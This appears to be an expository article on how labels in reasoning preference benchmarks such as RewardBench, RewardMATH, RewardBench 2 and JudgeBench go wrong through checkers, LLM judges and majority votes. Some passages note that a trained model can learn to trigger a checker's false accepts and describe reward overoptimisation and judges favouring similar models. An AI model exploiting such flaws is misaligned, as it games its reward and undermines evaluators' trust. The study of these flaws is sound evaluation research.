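# Reliability of LLM judges and model-generated labels in preference benchmarks for reasoning

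## How preference benchmarks for reasoning get their labels, and how the labels go wrong

A preference benchmark for reasoning is a fixed set of problems, usually in mathematics, science or programming, with solutions labeled as better or worse. Researchers use these benchmarks to test reward models and judges. A reward model takes a problem and a response and returns a number meant to reflect the response's quality. A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a response is correct, or which of several is best. Developers use reward models to train other language models and to pick one of many sampled answers, and they use judges to grade more text than people could read. The benchmark score is the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model or judge prefers the solution labeled as better.

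A school arithmetic problem might be to find what share of a hall's 64 seats is filled when 16 people sit down. One response divides 16 by 64 and answers 1/4. Another divides 16 by the 48 empty seats and answers 1/3. The two responses make a preference pair, and the label favours the first.

A reward model learns from many pairs of responses, each labeled to show which response is better. In the usual design, described in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the model scores each response, and training adjusts the scores to predict the labels. If two responses score s₁ and s₂, the estimated probability that the first is better is exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)). Scores of 2.0 for the answer 1/4 and 0.5 for the answer 1/3 give an 82% probability that 1/4 is better. The benchmark counts a pair as correct if the better response scores higher,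 regardless of the margin, so random guessing gets half the pairs right. Some benchmarks compare one better response with several worse ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses three worse responses, which lowers the accuracy of guessing to 25%.

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench, which they present as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models, partly because the older tests were noisy. Developers had been relying on held-out preference data, where annotators disagreed so often that accuracy had a ceiling between 60% and 70%. Labels for reasoning problems seem more reliable, because an answer is right or wrong whatever anybody prefers, and a program can often check it. How much more reliable they are in practice depends on who or what checked the answers.

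### From a problem to a labelled pair

Most pipelines follow similar steps. The builder takes a problem, often from an older test set with reference answers, and has one or more language models (the generators) write several solutions, with enough randomness that the solutions differ. A program extracts the final answer from each solution, for instance by finding a boxed expression or the last number in the text, and compares it with the reference answer. The builder then pairs a solution that matched with one that did not. *MDPO* (2025), a method for training models on preference pairs in mathematics, follows nearly the same steps. It keeps the problems on which the generator gave both correct and incorrect answers, which are also the more challenging ones.

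The comparison step can take several stages. *HSRM* (2026), a method for choosing among sampled solutions, extracts the answer with rules specific to each dataset, then normalises formatting and equivalent symbolic expressions. A language model judge that can see the reference answer settles the ambiguous cases, so the same set may mix labels from fixed rules with labels from a model.

Keeping only problems with mixed results also removes some problems whose reference answers are wrong. Suppose the stored answer to the seating problem is mistakenly 1/3. If all ten sampled solutions give 1/4, the program rejects all ten and the problem is dropped. If one of the ten gives 1/3, the problem stays, and its label favours the wrong solution. If extraction and comparison work correctly, a wrong reference answer can enter this kind of benchmark only when some generator has produced the same wrong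 answer.

### People, programs, judges and votes

Labeling can go wrong in two ways. A false accept, or false positive, is a wrong response marked correct, and a false reject, or false negative, is a correct response marked wrong. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong responses that are marked correct, and the false-reject rate is the share of correct responses that are marked wrong. People, answer checkers, judges and votes among models differ in which error they tend to make.

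People are the slowest labellers and usually the last resort, and their labels are also imperfect. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in studies of satellite images. Annotators should disagree less about mathematical problems with one definite answer, though they can still miss an error in a long counting argument. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when researchers treat an imperfect human label as the truth, the error rates they estimate for a judge measure its agreement with the annotator, and only indirectly its correctness.

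An answer checker is a program that extracts a final answer and compares it with the reference answer by fixed rules. It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same answer. Its errors are mostly rejections of correct answers written in a format the rules don't handle. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based checkers in mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at most 1% of the answers they accept are wrong, but that they recognise on average only 86% to 93% of correct answers.

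LLM judges handle unusual formats better than rule-based checkers do, but they more often accept wrong answers. In one comparison from the same survey, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker had a false-reject rate of 10.4% and no false accepts, while a language model had a false-reject rate of 16.2% and a false-accept rate of 33.6%. The pattern has exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

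When questions have no reference answer, as with those collected from chatbot users, benchmark builders sometimes sample many solutions from models and use the most common final answer as the reference. Malik and colleagues did this for the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 and used a small language model to match the solutions against that answer. They then checked every item by hand, because they considered even the best models unreliable on mathematical tasks. Without such a check, if most of the sampled solutions reach the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the reference and the correct solutions are labeled as the worse responses.

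### Where the errors get in

The seating problem is simple enough to show each weak point, starting with the problem statement. If it had asked for "the ratio of full seats", a reader could take that to mean the ratio of full seats to empty ones, and 1/3 would be a fair answer. Checking answers against 1/4, however carefully, would not fix that ambiguity.

The reference answer may be wrong because its writer made a typo or solved the problem incorrectly. Benchmarks that reuse these answers can inherit the errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found reasoning errors from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, in later benchmarks whose builders had assumed the original labels were correct.

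The next step is to extract the final answer. If a correct solution ends "they fill 1/4 of the seats, which leaves 48 free", a rule that takes the last number in the text will extract 48 and reject the solution. The checker then compares the extracted answer with the reference answer. If the reference is 1/4, a checker that matches strings will reject 0.25 or 25%. A looser checker may accept an answer that is close but wrong.

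The last weak point is that comparing final answers ignores the steps that led to them. A third response to the seating problem might write 16/64, strike out the 6 in each number, and reach the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Gupta and Joshi say that whether the label is wrong depends on its purpose. If it should record only the final answer, it is correct. If it should reflect valid reasoning, it is a false accept, which no comparison of final answers can detect.

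If the checker accepts a wrong solution and the other solution in the pair is also wrong, the pair has no right choice. When it rejects a correct solution that is paired with another correct one, the reward model gains or loses a point for an arbitrary preference. The label is reversed only when both errors occur in the same pair. A wrong reference answer causes this, because the checker accepts the solution that repeats the mistake and rejects the correct one. False rejects are more likely to affect benchmarks that include several rejected solutions per problem. If 2% of the rejected solutions are in fact correct and are spread at random, a set of three contains at least one correct solution about 6% of the time.

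Problem difficulty also affects label accuracy, even with the same checker. Suppose the checker accepts 2% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones. On hard problems, where the generator is right 10% of the time, 100 solutions yield 9 accepted correct ones and 1.8 accepted wrong ones, so one in six of the "better" solutions is wrong. On easy problems, where the generator is right 80% of the time, fewer than 1% of the accepted solutions are wrong, but the 100 solutions yield 8 rejected correct ones and 19.6 rejected wrong ones, so 29% of the "worse" solutions are correct. An error rate measured on one set of problems is therefore a poor guide to the pairs a builder will get from another.

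### Why it matters which items go wrong

Even an accurate error rate doesn't show which pairs are mislabelled, and this can affect how reward models rank. If a labeller errs on 6% of pairs at random, reward models of similar quality lose about the same number of points, and their ranking mostly stays the same. If a reward model errs on the same pairs as the labeller, it gains points for its mistakes. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar view of training where a checker's verdicts serve as the reward: random errors mostly slow learning, while a false accept that the model can learn to trigger may halt progress or ruin the training run, sometimes even when it was rare at the start.

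Models' errors are likely to overlap. Dividing by the empty seats is an easy mistake, and models that learned from similar text may all make it, whether they are writing the solution, grading it or scoring it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges favour models similar to themselves and that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

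A short formula separates the overlap that chance would produce from the rest. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two labellers, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. Then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the excess over chance. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the formula to two models that accept the same false claim. The formula follows from the definition of correlation for yes-or-no variables, so it holds for any two labellers, human or machine.

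Two labellers' error rates, p₁ and p₂, also limit how often both are wrong on the same item. This overlap cannot exceed the lower error rate, and it must be at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, which is negative, and so no constraint, when the rates are small. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. The overlap is then 0.5% of items if the errors are independent and at most 5%, a tenfold range with no change in either labeller's accuracy. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 2.5%. (Correlation cannot reach 1 here because the rates differ; its maximum is about 0.69.) The average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models were mostly between 0.25 and 0.42.

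A common way to clean labels is to ask two judges and keep only the items on which they agree. Malik and colleagues did this for the part of RewardBench 2 that tests factual accuracy, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as judges, and discarded around 30% of the items. This method removes errors that only one judge makes but keeps those that both make. If two judges gave yes-or-no verdicts with error rates of 10% and 5%, and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 90% of the items that the better judge gets wrong. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would disagree on only about half of those items, and the share of wrong labels among the items kept would rise from 0.6% to 2.7%.

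### What shared errors do to a benchmark score

The same bookkeeping works for a reward model and the labels that test it. Assume that in every pair one response really is better. Let e be the share of pairs with a wrong label, r the share on which the reward model picks the wrong response, and x the share on which both are wrong. At least one of them is wrong on e + r − x of the pairs, so both are right on 1 − e − r + x. When both are wrong about a pair they must have picked the same response, since there are only two, and that counts as agreement as well. The benchmark score is therefore

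score = 1 − e − r + 2x.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, gives this identity for any two binary classifiers and credits it to earlier work by Platanios and colleagues. The identity follows from counting alone, so it holds however the errors arise. With one better response and three worse ones, the sum changes slightly because a reward model and a label can both be wrong and still disagree. When both are wrong, the item adds to the score only if they pick the same wrong response.

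In a constructed example, 60 of 1,000 pairs have wrong labels (e = 6%). Reward model A errs on 10% of pairs, independently of the label errors, so the model and the label are both wrong on 0.6% of pairs. Reward model B errs on 12%, but it shares many of the labeller's mistakes, and the model and the label are both wrong on 4%.

| Of 1,000 pairs | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and label both right | 846 | 860 |
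| Only the label wrong | 54 | 20 |
| Only the model wrong | 94 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 40 |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Benchmark score | 85.2% | 90.0% |

B, the worse model, scores almost five points higher. Its lead comes from 40 pairs on which it chose the wrong response and the label agreed. The example assumes a correlation of about 0.43 between B's errors and the labeller's, which is just above the range that Gorbett and colleagues found, so it is extreme but plausible.

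The identity implies that a score overstates a reward model's true accuracy when the model agrees with more than half of the wrong labels, as B does with 40 out of 60. Because 6% of this benchmark's labels are wrong, a flawless reward model would score 94%, and a flawed one can score higher if more than half of its errors are on mislabeled pairs. Even when e and r are fixed, the score varies with the overlap, so a reward model that errs on 10% of pairs can score anything from 84% to 96% on this benchmark.

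Corrada-Emmanuel objects to multiplying two overall error rates to get the overlap of independent classifiers, because he defines independence separately for each of the two true classes. Varying difficulty causes the same problem in a benchmark. Suppose half the problems are hard, the labeller errs on 10% of hard pairs and 2% of easy ones, and the reward model errs on 18% and 2%. The averages are 6% and 10%, as for A. Even if the errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on 0.92% of pairs overall, instead of the 0.6% found by multiplying the averages. The extra overlap arises without any common misconception, because both err more often on hard problems.

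Researchers in fields that test against imperfect references have long known that errors in the reference distort measured accuracy. Foody's review, which covers medicine, computer science and environmental science, notes that an imperfect reference usually makes a classifier look worse than it is when their errors are independent, and can make it look better when their errors are strongly correlated. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a reference test finds 50% of the patients who have the disease and a new test finds 80%. Measured against the reference, the new test appears to find 80% if the two tests miss patients independently, and 96% if their misses have a correlation of 0.4. In the correlated case, the two tests miss the same 18% of patients and find the same 48%, which is 96% of the 50% that the reference finds.

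The document-classification benchmark RVL-CDIP shows how a model can score highly while repeating most of a benchmark's wrong labels. It contains 400,000 scanned pages, and the best reported accuracy on it is 98.8%. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed the whole collection and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. If the test portion has a similar error rate, a model that disagrees with the labels on 1.2% of pages must repeat the wrong label on at least 9.3% of them, or nearly nine in ten of the mislabelled pages. Its true accuracy could then be no higher than about 91%. These models had an unusually good chance to learn the errors because they trained on labels from the same source, and 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. A reward model would be in a comparable position if the same judge labelled both its training data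 and the benchmark.

When language models label the answers of other language models, the errors follow a regular pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and used the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed. Accuracy was often inflated most for models from the judge's own company. The size of the error depended on both the judge and the model under test, so Kim and colleagues recommend checking each such pairing against true answers rather than relying on a single error rate for the judge.

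## RewardBench, RewardMATH and RewardBench 2: three ways to build mathematics comparisons

Shared errors distort a benchmark score only where labels are wrong, but the mathematics pairs in RewardBench have a weakness that would remain even if every label were right. Lambert and colleagues paired the human-written reference solution to each of 447 problems with an incorrect solution generated by a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human preferences. They took the incorrect solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked model-written solutions step by step.

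A person therefore wrote every better response and GPT-4 wrote every worse one, so any consistent difference between their writing, such as length, also predicts the label. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human solutions average 218.9 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the machine-written ones 407.1, because people leave out routine steps. For the seating problem, a pair of this kind might set the single line "16/64 = 1/4" against two paragraphs that divide by the 48 empty seats. A rule that always chose the shorter text would get this pair right without doing any arithmetic. A reward model would also score higher here if its training data happened to favour terse textbook prose.

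In the earlier identity, e is zero, so the score equals 1 − r exactly and accurately measures how often the reward model picks the right response in these 447 pairs. It is a poor predictor of how well the reward model performs in use, where the candidates usually come from one language model and look much alike.

Kim, Kang and colleagues tested this suspicion by having GPT-4o rewrite the correct, human-written solutions step by step while leaving the incorrect GPT-4 solutions unchanged. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a reward model that had ranked near the top, scored much lower on the revised pairs, which they interpreted as a sign of length bias. The rewriting did not fully close the length gap, so even the revised pairs probably inflate some reward models' scores.

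### RewardMATH: one rewritten solution against nine wrong ones

The same group had already built a replacement, RewardMATH, described in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024). They objected that the two solutions in a RewardBench pair differ in form and that RewardBench relies on a single comparison per problem. RewardMATH also draws its problems from MATH-500, but gives each one a correct solution, which GPT-4 rewrote from the human one, and nine wrong solutions. The solutions came from 14 open and closed models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). A reward model earns credit only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time.

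*AceMath* (2024), which introduced a family of mathematics models and reward models, listed scores on the two benchmarks side by side. It copied some of its figures from the RewardMATH paper.

| Model | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 72.5% | 26.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9% | 37.3% |
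| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% |

Part of the fall comes from requiring a reward model to beat all nine wrong solutions. If it beat each one with probability q, independently, it would beat all nine with probability q⁹, so a q of 90% would give a score of 39%. By this formula, ArmoRM's 20.5% corresponds to a q of 84%. But the nine comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same correct solution, and a low score for that solution loses several of them at once. Random guessing, for example, beats any one wrong solution half the time and all nine 10% of the time, but the formula would give a q of 77%. ArmoRM's accuracy on single pairs from RewardMATH is therefore probably somewhat below 84%, which is still a large drop from 98.7%. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for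 LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoided the problem by turning RewardMATH back into pairs, drawing one of the nine wrong solutions at random for each of the 483 problems.

The change in ranking is better evidence, because a stricter scoring rule alone should leave the order mostly unchanged. ArmoRM leads this table on RewardBench but comes last among the trained reward models on RewardMATH. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM trails ArmoRM by 20 points on RewardBench and leads it by 31 on RewardMATH. It is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and *AceMath* suggests that human solutions give it too few steps to score. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports an even sharper reversal, in which Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b scored lower on RewardMATH than the reward model that came last on RewardBench.

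When Kim, Kang and colleagues asked language-model judges to grade each RewardMATH solution separately, most gave all ten solutions to a problem the same grade. RewardMATH counts a tie as a failure, so many judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero, well below guessing. These scores show that the grades are too coarse to separate the solutions, but they aren't evidence that the judges prefer wrong answers.

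A set with nine rejected solutions is also more likely to contain a labelling error. If 2% of rejected solutions are in fact correct, as the earlier example assumed, at least one is correct in 6% of sets of three and 17% of sets of nine. A flawless reward model with no preference among correct solutions would then score about 91% on sets of nine. GPT-4 can also introduce a mistake when it rewrites a correct human-written solution.

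### Testing the design against what reward models do in use

Whether RewardMATH's pairs are better, and not just harder, depends on what its scores predict. Developers often use a reward model for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n solutions and the reward model picks one. With few candidates, a mediocre reward model does little harm. As n grows, the pool contains more wrong solutions that the reward model overrates. Its picks can then stop improving or get worse even as the scores it gives them keep rising, a problem called reward overoptimisation.

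In their 2025 paper, Kim, Kang and colleagues turned it into a number. Two language models each wrote up to 1,024 solutions per problem, and 14 reward models chose among them. Let f be the fitted curve for a trusted measure of quality and g the curve for the reward model under test. The degree of overoptimisation is

γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx.

Here x is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the output from the language model's ordinary output. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.93 at n = 1,024. A γ near zero means that the reward model stays close to the trusted measure however strong the selection is. Measuring γ directly took more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so a benchmark that predicts γ with less computation would be useful.

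They then compared γ with scores from 16 benchmark designs. Four of them separate the two changes RewardMATH made to the source of the solutions. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark scores account for. The trusted measure here is final-answer correctness, and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B generated the solutions.

| Correct solution | Wrong solution from GPT-4 without preference training | Wrong solution from a randomly chosen model |
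|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The top left cell is RewardBench's design, and its scores predict almost nothing about overoptimisation. Rewriting the correct solution or varying the source of the wrong one raises r² a little, while doing both raises it much more. This would be expected if the problem is the contrast between the correct and wrong solutions, because changing only one leaves much of that contrast in place. The second language model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, shows a similar pattern, with figures of 0.01, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.60. Comparing the rewritten solution with nine wrong ones, as RewardMATH does, raises r² to 0.94 and 0.80 for the two language models. With only 14 reward models, small differences between these figures mean little, but the gap between 0.03 and 0.82 is hard to attribute to chance.

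Predicting γ is only a proxy for predicting useful results. Kim, Kang and colleagues also trained language models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses the reward model's scores as the training signal. One benchmark design had an r² close to 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with the PPO results, while another design exceeded 0.83 with the PPO results. They advise builders to monitor γ but not to design a benchmark around it.

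### Whether the rewrite leaves a cue of its own

RewardMATH removes the contrast between human and machine prose, but GPT-4 writes every correct solution. If other models write most of the wrong ones, a reward model could score higher by recognising GPT-4's writing.

In the 2025 version of the one-against-nine design, a program that recognised GPT-4o's writing perfectly but had no mathematical ability would pick the correct solution on at least 77% of problems, which is higher than any RewardMATH score in the table above. GPT-4o rewrote all the correct solutions but wrote 5.0% of the wrong ones, or 0.45 per set of nine on average. The program would therefore choose the solution written by GPT-4o, guessing among such solutions if there was more than one.

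Most of the reward models tested so far score between 20% and 40%, so they clearly don't work this way, and their low scores are sound evidence of weakness. High scores are harder to interpret, because a score of 69% could reflect mathematical skill alone or skill with some help from the source.

Kim, Kang and colleagues compared the lengths of the rewrites and the varied wrong solutions and found them similar. They did not directly test whether reward models recognize who wrote a solution, but another of their designs comes close. It compares three correct solutions with three wrong ones, all drawn from the same pool of models, so the correct solutions do not share a single writer. Its r² with γ is 0.94 and 0.84 for the two language models, compared with 0.94 and 0.80 for the design that uses the rewrite and nine wrong solutions. If many of the 14 reward models had been relying on GPT-4o's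 style, removing it should have made a larger difference. The comparison is imperfect because the number of solutions also changes.

Malik and colleagues scored responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on or from closely related models. The preference data used in training also had an effect. A reward model trained on a lot of GPT-4 text might therefore favour the rewrite for reasons unrelated to its correctness. A direct test would compare each rewrite with wrong solutions that GPT-4o wrote to the same problem. Some benchmarks, including JudgeBench, which tests judges, already take both responses in each pair from the same model.

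RM-Bench does so as well, and also deliberately varies style. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect responses, and each appears in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with headings and other formatting. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons, some of which set a plain correct response against an elaborate wrong one. *RM-Bench* (Liu et al., 2025) tested nearly 40 reward models on mathematics and other material. When style worked against correctness, even state-of-the-art models averaged 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which means that style influenced those choices more than correctness did.

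That result identifies a real fault, but style variations make a weak general test. Kim, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the RM-Bench design for mathematics and found that its r² with γ was 0.41. The same nine-way comparison reached 0.89 when it used three correct and three wrong solutions from different models. Three versions of one wrong solution contain the same mistake, so a reward model that misses it in one version will probably miss it in all three.

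### RewardBench 2: questions without an answer key

RewardBench and RewardMATH both start from published problems with reference answers. That makes labelling easier, but developers also use those problems to train and test language models, so a reward model's training data may already include them. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues mostly used unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots and agreed to share. The mathematics part has 183 of these questions, which came without reference answers and range from school geometry and physics to college-level calculus, combinatorics and chemistry.

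In place of an answer key, Malik and colleagues used the majority answer among 40 solutions to each question, five from each of eight language models, some general and some specialised in mathematics. Exact matching would fail because answers to users' questions differ in rounding, units and length, so they used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to compare the solutions with the majority answer. The small model also made mistakes, which was another reason to check by hand every set of one matching and three non-matching solutions.

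One published example shows that the format of these questions helps little. A user gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The correct response says that it is acute and scalene. All three wrong responses call it obtuse, and one of them states that 80° is greater than 90°. A program that compares answers would also need a rule for "acute" or "scalene" alone, which are both true but incomplete.

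### When a majority answer is good evidence

A vote over final answers is stronger evidence than a vote over yes-or-no verdicts. Solvers who get a problem wrong usually reach different answers, so if two reach the same number, it is probably right. Two judges who are both wrong about a solution always agree, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong verdict.

The size of the effect follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that a single solution is right with probability p, and that two wrong solutions give the same wrong answer with probability c. If two independent solutions agree, the chance that they are right is

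P(right | agree) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²c).

For yes-or-no verdicts, c is 1. If wrong answers spread evenly over 20 answers, c is 0.05. If half of the wrong solutions share one misreading and the rest spread evenly over 20 other answers, c is about 0.26.

| Chance that one solution is right | Yes-or-no verdicts (c = 1) | Half of the errors share a misreading (c ≈ 0.26) | Errors scatter over 20 answers (c = 0.05) |
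|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 16% | 41% | 79% |

When errors on a hard problem are scattered, taking the most frequent answer turns solvers who are usually wrong into a fairly good source of labels. Most of that benefit is lost when many solvers misread the problem in the same way. Adding solutions widens the difference between these cases, because with enough of them the most frequent answer wins almost every time. Suppose that 30% of solutions to the seating problem give 1/4, 40% mistakenly divide by the empty seats and give 1/3, and the rest scatter. Among 40 solutions, about 12 will give 1/4 and 16 will give 1/3. With 400 solutions, 1/3 would be nearly certain to win the vote. Questions with only a few natural answers, such as the one about the triangle, are at greater risk because wrong solutions are more likely to agree.

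*AceMath* measured how often the majority answer is wrong. It drew eight solutions at a time from a pool written by eight models, several of which are also in the RewardBench 2 pool, and compared the most common answer with the reference answer. The most common answer was wrong on 3.8% of problems in GSM8K, which has grade-school problems, 16.9% in MATH-500, and 57.3% in OlympiadBench, which has olympiad-level problems.

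*AceMath* also reports how often at least one of the eight solutions was right, which helps show what damage a wrong majority would do. On MATH-500, at least one solution was right on 91.8% of problems, while the majority was right on 83.1%. On the 8.7% of problems that make up the difference, about half of the majority's failures, a correct solution was outvoted. A pipeline that trusted the vote could label that solution as one of the worse responses. On OlympiadBench, a correct solution was outvoted on 16.3% of problems. All eight solutions were wrong on another 41%, so a comparison set built from one of those problems would have no correct choice.

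Averaged over seven problem sets, the majority answer was correct 65.0% of the time. Several general-purpose reward models did worse when choosing among the same solutions, but AceMath-72B-RM reached 69.5%. A benchmark labelled by majority alone would mark a model like this down on some problems where it correctly sided with the minority.

Results from reinforcement learning can make majority labels look more reliable than they are. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) trained a model on its own majority answers, rewarding each solution that matched. Only 37% of the majority answers were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. Most solutions to a hard problem are wrong in different ways, so most of them don't match the majority answer even when it is wrong too. If the true answer is 12 and the majority answer is 15, a solution whose answer is 7 rightly earns no reward.

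This protection applies only to a benchmark's worse responses. The better response is chosen from solutions that match the majority answer, so it is wrong whenever the majority is wrong. With majority answers that were right 37% of the time, the labels on the worse responses could be mostly correct while 63% of the "better" responses were incorrect.

The RewardBench 2 labels are therefore credible because they were checked by hand. The vote and the small model served mainly to select sets for a person to check, and their errors could survive only if that person missed them. Some errors could get past a checker, who may adopt the same misreading after seeing many solutions agree on a plausible answer. Checking also cannot restore questions that never became candidates. If all 40 solutions give the same wrong answer, there are no non-matching solutions to build a set from, and the question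 is dropped. As a result, the benchmark probably contains too few problems on which models share a mistake.

### Two judges and spot checks

The part of RewardBench 2 that tests factual accuracy used two LLM judges and kept a set of responses only if they agreed. GPT-4o marked individual responses as accurate or inaccurate, which supplied sets of one accurate response and three inaccurate ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate response in each set. The benchmark's builders inspected only a sample of the sets that were kept.

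Some features of this process make the labels more reliable. A judge guessing at random would match GPT-4o's choice in only a quarter of the sets, so agreement is stronger evidence here than it would be between two yes-or-no verdicts. Some responses also came from models instructed to insert subtle factual errors, so there is reason to call them inaccurate without relying on the judges. However, GPT-4o also wrote some of the responses it judged.

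Malik and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a judge on the finished benchmark, and it scored 73.3% on factual accuracy. A set could enter the factual accuracy part only if the same model had earlier picked the labelled response, so the model reversed or no longer clearly made roughly a quarter of its earlier choices. Differences in the prompt, the answer format and random sampling may explain the change. Agreement between two judges therefore depends partly on how they were asked on one occasion.

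### Scores on the RewardBench 2 mathematics questions

In the results Malik and colleagues published, which cover models up to 2025, general-purpose language models acting as judges had the best mathematics scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The highest-scoring trained reward model among the leaders, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 74.9%.

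Judges score much higher on RewardBench 2 than they did on RewardMATH. The models are newer, and the evaluation is also more lenient. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts, one asking for the best of the four responses and one asking for a separate rating of each, and reported whichever worked better. They too found that judges often give several responses the same rating, but they gave partial credit for ties. A judge that rated every response equally would score 25% on RewardBench 2 and zero on RewardMATH.

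The set has 183 questions, so each is worth 0.55 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6 for the Skywork model, and the gap between their scores is too large to be explained by chance in which questions the set contains. The Skywork model's 77.6% is one question better than the 77.0% of a related Skywork model.

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on top of several language models. In mathematics, one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6%, while one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model ten times larger, scored 69.9%. They attribute this to the Qwen models' strength in mathematics. Shared errors could also explain it, because three of the eight models that voted on the reference answers belong to the Qwen family and supplied 15 of the 40 solutions. If some majority answers were Qwen mistakes, a reward model built on Qwen would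 gain from repeating them. The hand check makes this unlikely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest although no Gemini model took part in the vote.

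## JudgeBench: pairs from a single model, labelled by an answer key

JudgeBench is a set of 350 preference pairs for testing judges, built from exam and contest questions that already have reference answers. RewardBench 2's mathematics questions came without answers, so people had to check the labels. GPT-4o wrote both responses in every JudgeBench pair. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted pairs that are hard to judge but whose labels don't depend on taste. They argue that crowdsourced annotators who cannot check a hard solution may choose the longer or more plausible response.

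The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The logic puzzles and competition mathematics come from LiveBench, and the programming problems come from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and an automatic check marked each response right or wrong. Tan and colleagues dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and formed pairs of responses to the rest. They reasoned that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

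This filter kept only 347 of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions (100 from each of 14 disciplines), because GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to only those. Tan and colleagues drew 11 pairs per discipline from them, for a total of 154 knowledge pairs. The benchmark also has 98 reasoning pairs, 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs.

### What a single writer removes and what it adds

Taking both responses from one model mostly removes the style and source cues described earlier, and a judge cannot rely on one model making more obvious mistakes than the other. Length is also of little help, since correct responses in JudgeBench average 562.29 tokens and incorrect ones 561.16.

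Using a single model to write the pairs may make them unusually hard for that model to judge, because JudgeBench keeps only questions the model answered inconsistently. To measure this, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude beat GPT-4o on GPT-4o's pairs, 64.3% to 56.6%, but trailed it on Claude's own pairs, 44.8% to 53.9%.

To separate the two effects, suppose that Claude's pairs are harder than GPT-4o's and lower every judge's score by d points, and that a model scores a further h points lower when judging its own pairs. Moving from GPT-4o's pairs to Claude's then lowers Claude's score by d + h = 19.5 points. It lowers GPT-4o's by only d − h = 2.7 points, because GPT-4o is no longer judging its own pairs. This gives d ≈ 11 and h ≈ 8. These figures are rough, because they assume that h is the same for both models and the two sets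 differ somewhat in their mix of subjects. But an 8-point effect is larger than Claude's 7.7-point lead over GPT-4o on the original set.

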